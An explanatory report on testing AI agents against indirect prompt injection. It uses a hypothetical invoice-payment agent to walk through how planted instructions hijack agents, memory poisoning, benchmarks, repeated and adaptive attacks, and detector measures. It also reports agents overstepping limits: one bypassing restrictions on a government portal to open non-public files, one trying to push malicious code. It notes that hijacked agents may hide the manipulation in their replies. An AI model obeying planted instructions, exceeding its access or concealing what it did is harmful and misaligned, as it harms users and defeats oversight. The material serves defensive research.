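# Testing the security of AI agents beyond single prompt injections

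## What is tested when an AI agent is attacked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory or other systems so that its outputs cause actions. A model alone produces only text, but if it is connected to a mailbox, a file system and a payment account, that text can send a message, delete a folder or move money. People already use agents to write software and browse the web. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes agents as increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence.

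Security testing of AI agents examines what an attacker can get an agent to do, and how well its owners can prevent, notice, stop and explain it. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier research mostly studied one kind of attack or one component at a time, and that prompt injection got most of the attention. They treat an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI. The model plans and chooses the next step, memory holds facts and past actions, and some tools only fetch information while others change things. To update a file, for example, the model works out the steps, calls one tool to read the file, writes the new content and calls another tool to save it. Ordinary software largely follows steps its programmers fixed beforehand, but an agent can choose its steps as it goes, based on whatever text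 it has in front of it. An attacker who can add to that text may therefore be able to change the steps.

### A line of small print

A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent opens each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the purchase order, pays it if the two match, and saves a short note on the supplier for next time. Then an invoice arrives with an extra line in small print, addressed to the agent, directing the payment to a different bank account.

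That line is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent reads (such as a web page, an email or a tool result) to make it act for an attacker. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes three parties in such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source the agent consults. The source has no authority over the agent, and security fails when the source's content steers the agent's reasoning or actions as if it did. Here the accounts department is the user and the invoice is the source. The attacker needs only an address to which suppliers send invoices, not a password or access to the firm's systems.

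Such a line can work because the agent has no built-in way to keep its sources apart. As *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains, the user's request and a retrieved email reach the model as one stream of tokens, or fragments of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, in which attackers slip database commands into the fields of a web page. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which tell the database in advance what is command and what is data, so that it never runs data as commands. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can make an attack harder by marking outside text as data or training the model to give it less weight.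 David C nonetheless thinks it very possible that nobody will ever close the gap completely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the computer security term "confused deputy", which means a trusted program that an outsider manipulates into using powers the outsider lacks.

### Tools, permissions, memory and monitoring

If some injections will always get through, the harm they do depends largely on the model's tools and permissions. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that an injection that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent run unauthorised code or leak data. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise say that an agent's permissions "directly determine the level of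 risk" it can introduce.

The invoice firm could have set up its agent to draft payments for a clerk to release, or to pay any sum to any account itself. The same model could follow the same malicious instruction in an invoice under either setup. With the first, the clerk would have an odd draft to query, but with the second, the firm would have lost money. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

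Kim and colleagues sort these design choices by their effect on risk. Outside data, lasting memory and third-party tools give an attacker more ways in, and letting the model set its own workflow gives the attacker more chances to hijack its reasoning. How much harm results depends mainly on which sensitive data the agent can access, which actions it can take, and what its interface does automatically, such as fetching web addresses. They give the real example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been patched. A malicious document in a company email could enter the assistant's retrieval system and make the assistant send private data to an attacker's server, without the user doing anything. The attack needed a way to get the document into the system, access to private data, and a way to send that data out, and only some of this depends on the model's judgement.

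One published suggestion, which David C credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's invoice would then have no more power to pay than the stranger has, even if the model failed to detect an attack.

Monitoring matters for a different reason, which is that even complete records can mislead the people who rely on them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with a hypothetical scenario similar to the invoice case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs look legitimate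 because a trusted agent performed every action in them.

Memory, finally, spreads an attack over time. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of attacks on agentic systems, divide an attack into six stages, which the invoice can pass through in order:

1. Insertion: the attacker puts the line into the invoice.
2. Exposure and selection: the agent opens the document.
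3. Interpretation and planning: the model takes the line as an instruction, or as evidence that the supplier has changed banks.
4. Activation and action: the agent calls the payment tool.
5. Persistence and propagation: the agent saves the new account number in its supplier notes, or passes it to another agent.
6. Detection, containment and recovery: the firm finds out, limits the damage and repairs it.

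Insertion and activation can happen on different days. The agent might leave this invoice unpaid for an unrelated reason, such as a missing order number, but save the new bank details and use them a month later to pay a genuine invoice. The review classes 34 attacks as poisoning of memory or stored documents, and 31 of them take effect only when the agent later retrieves the planted material. Testers who show the agent one document and read one reply would miss these 31.

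### After the refusal

If an agent refuses to follow a malicious instruction in an invoice, that shows only that one attack failed once. The model may respond differently to the same prompt on another run, and the attacker can send another invoice with different wording. Testers therefore repeat attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. More demanding tests use adaptive attacks, which the tester tailors to the particular defence instead of choosing from a fixed list.

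A payment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, the bank's rules on new accounts may block a payment the agent tried to make. Those rules protect the firm whichever model it uses, whereas a model that refuses the payment now may make it after its next update.

Another thing to test is whether anyone notices the attack. If the agent refuses but nobody reads the log, the accounts department does not know that somebody is trying to rob it. David C expects most attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early, provided that someone records and reads them. An alarm on every change of bank details would catch this invoice, but it would also flag every supplier who really has moved banks. The share of harmless cases that a detector flags is its false-alarm rate, and staff who face too many false alarms may stop checking them.

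*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) compares two incidents that show how much detection matters. In both, an agent overstepped while pursuing its own task, without a planted instruction. During a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. In the other incident, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, received notice twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

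Incident correlation means joining events from several sessions, agents or logs into one recognised attack. For example, someone at the firm has noticed the invoice. A similar one reached a sister company last week, and the week before that, an agent in another office tried twice to pay an unfamiliar account and failed. Each event looks like a clerical oddity. Without incident correlation, the firm will close them as three minor tickets and not recognise that they belong to the same campaign.

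Containment covers the limits on what a compromised or misbehaving agent can reach, and the means of stopping it. Examples of limits are a payment cap and a list of approved accounts that the agent cannot edit. Switching the agent off may not stop payments already waiting in a queue. Goli asks for a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions. Even after this procedure, the false account number stays in the supplier notes until somebody removes it.

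After an attack, whether or not it succeeded, forensic reconstruction uses preserved records to establish what happened, in what order and from which source. It relies mainly on the trace, the saved record of a run, which includes requests, inputs, tool calls, results and any explanations the agent gave. Goli notes that without a record of what the agent took in, investigators can reconstruct its actions but cannot reliably establish what influenced them. For example, if a firm keeps the payment log but deletes the invoice, it can prove that the agent paid the wrong account but may be unable to say why. Reconstruction is harder when the work is divided among several agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents mistakenly approves a payment, and their fragmented logs obscure the decision that caused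 the mistake.

"The model refused" answers only the first question in this sequence, and may overstate even that answer. If the payment tool in the firm's test system never worked, every attack on it would appear to fail. A result is valid if it supports the claim drawn from it, and *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* warns that an agent benchmark can easily measure something other than what it is said to measure while producing reasonable-looking numbers.

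### Red, blue and purple teams

Organisations that want to test the whole sequence usually need people on both sides of the attack. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The red team aims to improve the defences by showing what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders. The blue team defends, typically over a significant period and in realistic operating conditions, while a neutral white team referees. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), written for attack simulations at European financial institutions, describes purple teaming as a collaboration between red-team testers and the blue team. At the invoice firm, the red team would write and send the false invoice, and the blue team would be whoever watches the payment alerts.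 In a purple exercise, they would work out together why no alert came.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation reused the colours in Cold War simulations for the US government. The US National Security Agency applied red teaming to the security of classified systems in the 1980s, and the AI field took it up widely after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

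Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming has narrowed, with most AI red teaming looking for flaws in a single model and neglecting the larger system in which the model works. Such an exercise could show that the model refuses the planted line, but it would not test the alerts, the payment rules or the logs.

### How much of this researchers have studied

Truong-Le and colleagues give the best available count of where research effort has gone. They screened 186 candidate sources, including papers, security advisories and incident reports, with a cutoff of July 2026, and kept 98. They extracted 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards from those 98 sources and sorted the safeguards into five types.

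| Type of safeguard | What it does | Example in the invoice case | Number (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Blocks malicious content or unsafe choices | Check the invoice's origin before the agent reads it | 247 (54.6%) |
| Detective | Identifies suspicious content or behaviour | Raise an alert when bank details change | 141 (31.2%) |
| Containment | Limits the effects of an attack that succeeds | Require a clerk's approval for new accounts | 48 (10.6%) |
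| Corrective | Removes or repairs what the attack corrupted | Delete the false account number from memory | 14 (3.1%) |
| Recovery | Supports the response afterwards | Notify others who hold the false details | 2 (0.4%) |

The reviewers also recorded each case in which a source explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack, and found 660 such pairs. For 382 of them (57.9%), nobody had evaluated the safeguard against that attack. Among the 278 pairs with a direct assessment, coverage was strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" means that the safeguard addresses the core of the attack and leaves it little chance of success under the test conditions. Fewer than 5% of all the pairs were shown to meet that standard, though some of the untested safeguards may work well.

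Truong-Le and colleagues caution that their counts describe the literature, not how common or dangerous these attacks are in practice. Several attacks can come from one source, so the entries are not independent observations. Sorting them also took judgement. Before reconciling their records, the two coders agreed on the type of safeguard in 69% of the cases they could compare, and the review mentions logging under both detection and recovery, so the figure of two recovery safeguards is uncertain. It may also be too low, because firms revoke passwords and restore backups as routine IT work, which a search for research on agent attacks would tend to miss. Still, disagreements of that size could hardly explain the gap between 247 preventive safeguards and the 16 that repair damage or help with the aftermath.

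## How prevention is measured

A prevention test gives an agent an ordinary job, plants an instruction in something the agent will read, and then checks whether the attacker got what they wanted. To test its invoice agent, the hypothetical firm would first build a copy of the agent's surroundings, with a mailbox, a set of purchase orders and a bank account, all filled with invented data. The test then has four steps:

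1. The testers give the agent a legitimate task, such as paying this month's invoice from one supplier.
2. They plant an instruction in the invoice, in a place where an outsider could really have put it.
3. They define the attacker's goal in terms a program can check, such as a payment of any size to one particular account.
4. When the agent stops, a program inspects the final state of the mock bank. It looks for a payment to the attacker's account and, separately, for the correct payment to the supplier.

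The program checks the bank's ledger because the agent's final reply may not match it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that a hijacked agent may leave the manipulation out of that reply or invent a plausible reason for what it did.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for many later tests of this kind. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. Each setting has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the test pairs every task with every goal. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 scenarios. The four settings together have 97 tasks, 27 goals and 629 scenarios. Ordinary code decides each outcome. An earlier benchmark used a second language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that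 an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

### Three measures

AgentDojo produces three numbers for each agent:

- Task success without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- Task success under attack is the share of scenarios in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without side effects from the attack.
- Attack success rate, in AgentDojo, is the share of scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal.

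An agent that does nothing gets a perfect attack success rate of 0%, because it makes no payments at all, including to the attacker. Its uselessness shows only in the other two measures, on which it also scores 0%.

Real defences can also reduce attacks while making the agent less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that scanned everything the agent's tools returned and stopped the agent whenever it flagged an injection. This cut the attack success rate to 8%, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Another defence made the model choose the tools it would need before it read any outside data. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacker's goal required sending or changing something. That defence cannot help when the user's task requires the same tools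 as the attack, as in 17% of the scenarios. The invoice agent is one such case because it needs the payment tool to do its job.

A low attack success rate can also result from incompetence. In the 2024 tests, even the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and more capable models tended to be easier to hijack. Weaker models often accepted the attacker's instruction but failed to carry it out. One attacker goal in the travel setting required the model to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information. OpenAI's GPT-4o never did both, so the attack scored 0%, but it often did one of them, which could still harm the user.

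AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal by itself, as though the user had asked for it, to distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that are unable to carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this as a baseline for what the agent can achieve under the best conditions. If the agent cannot complete the goal even then, its failure under attack is not evidence of security. The link between capability and vulnerability has since weakened, with Dziemian and colleagues finding only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across 13 much newer models.

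Task success under attack also captures disruption that doesn't benefit the attacker. If an injection distracts the invoice agent so badly that it pays nobody, the attacker gains no money, but the firm's supplier still goes unpaid. Most of the 2024 models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of task success when an injection was present.

### What followed AgentDojo

Researchers still use AgentDojo, which had grown to more than 900 scenarios by June 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, describes running 13 models from six providers through all four settings to find out whether comparisons between models still hold when the attack arrives by another route.

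Newer benchmarks mostly use longer and less predictable tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn as having open-ended tasks in shopping, daily life and the software-sharing site GitHub, with some outside material containing instructions that help with the user's task. An agent that ignores every instruction in outside material would resist all the planted ones, but it would also ignore a supplier's reasonable request to quote a reference number. Such an agent would do worse on a test that includes helpful instructions.

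*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) combines simulated environments with an automated attacker and a benchmark. Its tests found weaknesses in both the model and the harness, the software around the model. *FrontierBreach*, from the AI security company PromptArmor, gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It then uses fixed checks to establish whether the attacker achieved something serious, such as data theft or ransomware.

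Another extension is for agents that pass work to each other. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a preprint by James Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose defence for such systems had a 0% attack success rate on the MultiAgentDojo benchmark. On a separate benchmark, average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each agent individually. That is a small drop, but the two numbers come from different tasks, so they do not show how much the defence lowers task success in the scenarios where it stopped every attack.

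### Why one attempt is too few

A model's response varies from run to run, so an attacker who can send a hundred invoices for almost nothing needs only one to get through.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If an agent resists 99% of attempts, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time.

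The calculation assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that half the scenarios are immune and each attempt has a 2% chance of success in the other half. The single-attempt average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios, or about 43% of all scenarios. At the extreme, the attack might succeed every time in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, in which case repeating it would not help the attacker.

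| How the weakness is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Half have a 2% chance, half are immune | 1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| One in 100 always fails, the rest are immune | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who tried each scenario once could not tell these three agents apart. If attempts are independent, the single-attempt average only narrows the repeated-attempt figure to a range. The lowest possible figure is the average itself, as in the bottom row, and the highest is the figure that would result if all scenarios were equally weak, as in the top row.

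Real attempts are seldom fully independent. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, while one who keeps sending much the same text may do worse and may also give the defenders time to notice. Testers therefore have to measure the results of many attempts directly instead of calculating them from the formula.

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early and influential experiment, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous October. CAISI's staff fixed bugs in the existing scenarios and added more serious attacker goals, including mass theft of files and running a malicious program on the user's computer. For five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding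 a ransom, the average attack success rate was 57% on a single attempt. It rose to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times.

The rise is smaller than the simple formula predicts. If every scenario had a 57% chance of failure per attempt, almost none would have withstood 25 attempts. About a fifth did, so the chance of failure must have varied widely between scenarios. CAISI's results also varied widely by goal. Attempts to make the agent run the malicious program often worked, while attempts to steal files on a large scale rarely did. An average over the five goals gives the harmless email as much weight as the ransom demand, so CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately.

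### Repeated attempts in system cards

By 2026, some developers were publishing repeated-attempt rates themselves in system cards, which report test results for new models. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's cards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to another card, gives the figures for Claude Mythos Preview.

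| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | Indirect injection benchmark | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Mythos Preview | Indirect injection benchmark | 100 | 4.8% |
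| Opus 4.8 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The first four rows concern Opus 4.6. The model withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment, but attackers usually succeeded when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, so no single number describes how secure it is. Anthropic's safeguards around the model helped, but attackers still succeeded more often than not after 200 attempts.

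Mythos Preview resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.6. When it operated a computer, a single attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. In a test of web browsing, attackers breached one of 148 environments, or 0.68%, compared with 80.41% for the older model. But on the injection benchmark, the attack success rate against Mythos Preview rose from about 0.1% to 4.8% over 100 attempts, and to 6.1% when the model reasoned at length before acting. Measuring only the first attempt would therefore underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker roughly fiftyfold.

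For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but a sample of 129 cannot show that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, a true rate of about 2.3% would still produce no successes in one such test out of twenty. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

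A prevention score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second figure means that 2.87% of single attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at each scenario could succeed in anywhere from 2.87% to about 95% of scenarios, depending on how evenly the weakness is spread across them.

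### Attacks made for the target

Repeating the same attack shows how lucky an attacker needs to be, but not how well the agent resists attacks adapted to it, which CAISI also tested. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks far better than its predecessor did, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to design new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on one random set of workspace tasks and tested them on another. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which they were not designed for.

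Both numbers are for the same model. Anthropic had made it better at resisting known attacks, and the old test measured that improvement correctly. But the test did not measure how well it would resist an attacker who had studied the model.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, similarly re-tested 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. The original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with methods they judged likely to work against it, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

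Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside material. Attack success rates against them were as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks but exceeded 95% for both under adaptive attack. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Separate detectors, which scan text for injections, did little better, with attack success above 90% against three of the four and 71% against PIGuard.

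Attackers also succeeded more often when they knew how the defence worked. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls from the two runs. Attackers with no explicit knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Since attackers may read published research, the higher figure is the safer basis for a decision.

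Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort that takes. The invoice firm therefore cannot learn from their percentages whether an attacker would need ten invoices or ten thousand. A defence that an expert can eventually beat may still stop casual attackers, which is why the researchers describe detectors as useful but limited. But their results do refute the original papers' suggestion that almost no attacks get through.

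On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search found a successful attack in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively found one in every case. A developer who had run only the automated search would have counted almost a third of those cases as secure.

### Public competitions

Competitions test agents against many human attackers at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public contest whose organisers built a benchmark from 4,700 of the submitted attacks, covering 44 kinds of agent deployment. They ran these attacks against 19 leading models, some of which had not been in the contest. Most agents violated their policies on nearly every target behaviour within roughly 10 to 100 attack queries per behaviour. The organisers had selected high-quality attacks, so the result applies to an attacker who already has a good collection.

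Dziemian and colleagues analyse a later contest focused on indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan ran it with support from several developers and from government institutes in the UK and the US. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, 15 involved coding and 8 operating a computer screen. In nearly all the scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most, a language model also scored the agent's final reply, and an attack that caused the harmful action still counted as a failure if the reply showed any sign of it.

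Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, so when it ended, participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of the 271,588 attempts the organisers recorded. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of those submitted. The system cards instead give the share of scenarios that an attacker breached within 15 or 200 attempts. Even when the denominators match, differences in tasks and attackers can make a comparison misleading.

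Participants also had advantages that most real attackers lack. They saw the conversation before the injection point and knew which action they had to cause. But each attack was limited to a single turn, so they could not respond to what the agent did next. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

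The 8,648 successful attacks may not reveal 8,648 different weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and a reworded copy would pass that filter. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of successful attacks may consist of one attack repeated, which matters to anyone who wants to train an agent on the results.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

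The argument for a fixed set of attacks is that only the agent changes between tests. A developer can run the same 629 scenarios before and after an update, and if attacks succeed twice as often, the attacks cannot be the reason. Other researchers can also repeat the test cheaply on a dozen models. An adaptive test does not automatically offer these advantages, because its result depends on who the attackers were, how long they worked and what they knew. In the Gray Swan contest, participants spread their efforts unevenly over models and scenarios, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the outcome. Nasr and colleagues also caution that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences.

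Fixed tests become easier over time. Developers can train their models on published attacks, deliberately or not, while real attackers move on to new ones. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero reported attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Replacing an old test restores the difficulty, but the new results can't be directly compared with earlier ones. Anthropic, for example, assessed its Sonnet 5 model's robustness to prompt injection partly on a new benchmark.

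A buyer needs both kinds of test. A fixed test is better for checking whether an update made the agent worse, while an adaptive test gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could do. Even so, a good result on an adaptive test is provisional, because it shows only that the defence withstood the skilled attackers who tried to break it.

Several test designers have looked for a compromise. Debenedetti and colleagues keep AgentDojo's tasks and checks fixed but let researchers add new attacks, because they consider it very easy to build a defence that stops any one known attack. CAISI makes adaptive results more credible by testing attacks on tasks that were not used to develop them. Both competitions hold back most or all of their attacks. Gray Swan publishes its testing software and 95 attacks that worked on an openly available model but on none of the closed ones. It gives the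 full collection to the British and American institutes and plans new contests every quarter. Secrecy keeps the attacks useful for longer, but it also prevents outside researchers from inspecting the whole test.

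## How detection is measured

A prevention test counts the attacks that reach their goal, while a detection test counts the attacks that set off an alert, whether or not they succeed. An agent can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

### What a detector sees

A detector is a program that examines some of what an agent reads or does and estimates how likely it is to be part of an attack. It may be a list of suspicious phrases, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, or a large language model that answers yes or no. Many detectors produce a score, and the owner sets the threshold above which it counts as a flag. The owner also decides whether a flag withholds the text, warns the agent, blocks the action or alerts a person.

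The invoice firm could put a detector in any of three places:

- Before the model reads the invoice, a detector can scan the text for planted instructions. It may find the malicious line before any harm occurs, but it cannot know whether the agent would have obeyed.
- Before an action runs, a detector can compare the payment with what the user asked for. It may stop a payment to a strange account even if the invoice looked harmless.
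- After the run, a detector can go through the trace, together with other records such as network traffic. It has the most evidence at this point, but the money may already have gone.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with detectors in the first two places. One scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to any text it flags. The other, a classifier that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the results because they can contain planted instructions, and the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. As a result, the classifier lacks some context. If the agent is about to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier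 cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

### Four measures

- Detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags.
- False-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real attacks.
- Detection delay is the time between the start of an attack and the alert.

How much a delay in detection matters depends on how fast the harm happens. An alert ten minutes after a fraudulent payment is useful if the bank holds payments overnight, but nearly useless if they clear in seconds. Benchmarks that score one text or one action at a time, like those below, cannot measure this delay.

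Raising the detection rate usually raises the false-alarm rate too, as in Anthropic's action classifier. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. A slower second stage then reasons about the actions the first stage flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
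| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is "overeager" if it goes beyond what the user had authorised. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, since a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a month and attackers target 10 of those sessions. The company's detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 9 of the 10 attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless sessions. Precision is therefore 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9%, and an analyst will open about 112 alerts for each real attack found.

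In general, if *b* is the share of sessions under attack (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

| Sessions under attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, as in many test sets | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
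| 10 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 47% |

The same detector does very well on a balanced test set but performs poorly at the company, where attacks are rare. Catching every attack instead of nine in ten would hardly change its precision, but cutting false alarms a hundredfold would make nearly half the alerts real.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, hides the problem. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of these sessions correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) makes a similar point about a public collection of attacks on an email assistant. Fully successful attacks made up 0.814% of the data in one phase and 0.337% in the other, so a detector for such attacks would be more than 99% accurate even if it never flagged one.

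Figures from a deployed browser agent suggest that real injections can be rare even among suspicious pages. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with more than a million web pages that either the agent's own injection classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged. They had three language models judge each page twice, and kept the page if at least four of the six votes found a working injection. 5.3% of the pages passed. The sample mixes the classifier's flags with pattern matches, so this figure is not the classifier's precision. But even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, about nine in ten of its roughly 603,000 flags would have been wrong by this standard.

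Reviewing the 1,009 alerts in the example would take 84 hours at five minutes each, and reviewers may become less attentive as they go. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment on a similar task. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. According to the trade press article *Fewer confirmation prompts*, the testers' refusal rate fell to around 5% after about 50 requests in a row. The testers had less to lose than employees would, because they were not working on their own projects. Permission requests also differ from security alerts, but both tasks involve finding a rare dangerous item among many harmless ones.

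A false-alarm rate should also be stated with its unit, such as a piece of text, a web page or an action. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a combination of detectors flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and similar pieces of text. Web pages in that part of the test had 6.7 such pieces on average, so about 15.5% of harmless pages would trigger a flag if the errors are independent. Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per action, so on the same assumption a session with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic limits the disruption by telling the agent why it blocked an action and letting it try another way. It brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

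### Tests on web pages

*MPIDetector* (2026) points out that many collections of injections contain attacks but no harmless requests, so they cannot be used to measure false alarms. WAInjectBench contains both. It tested 12 detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, and on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images.

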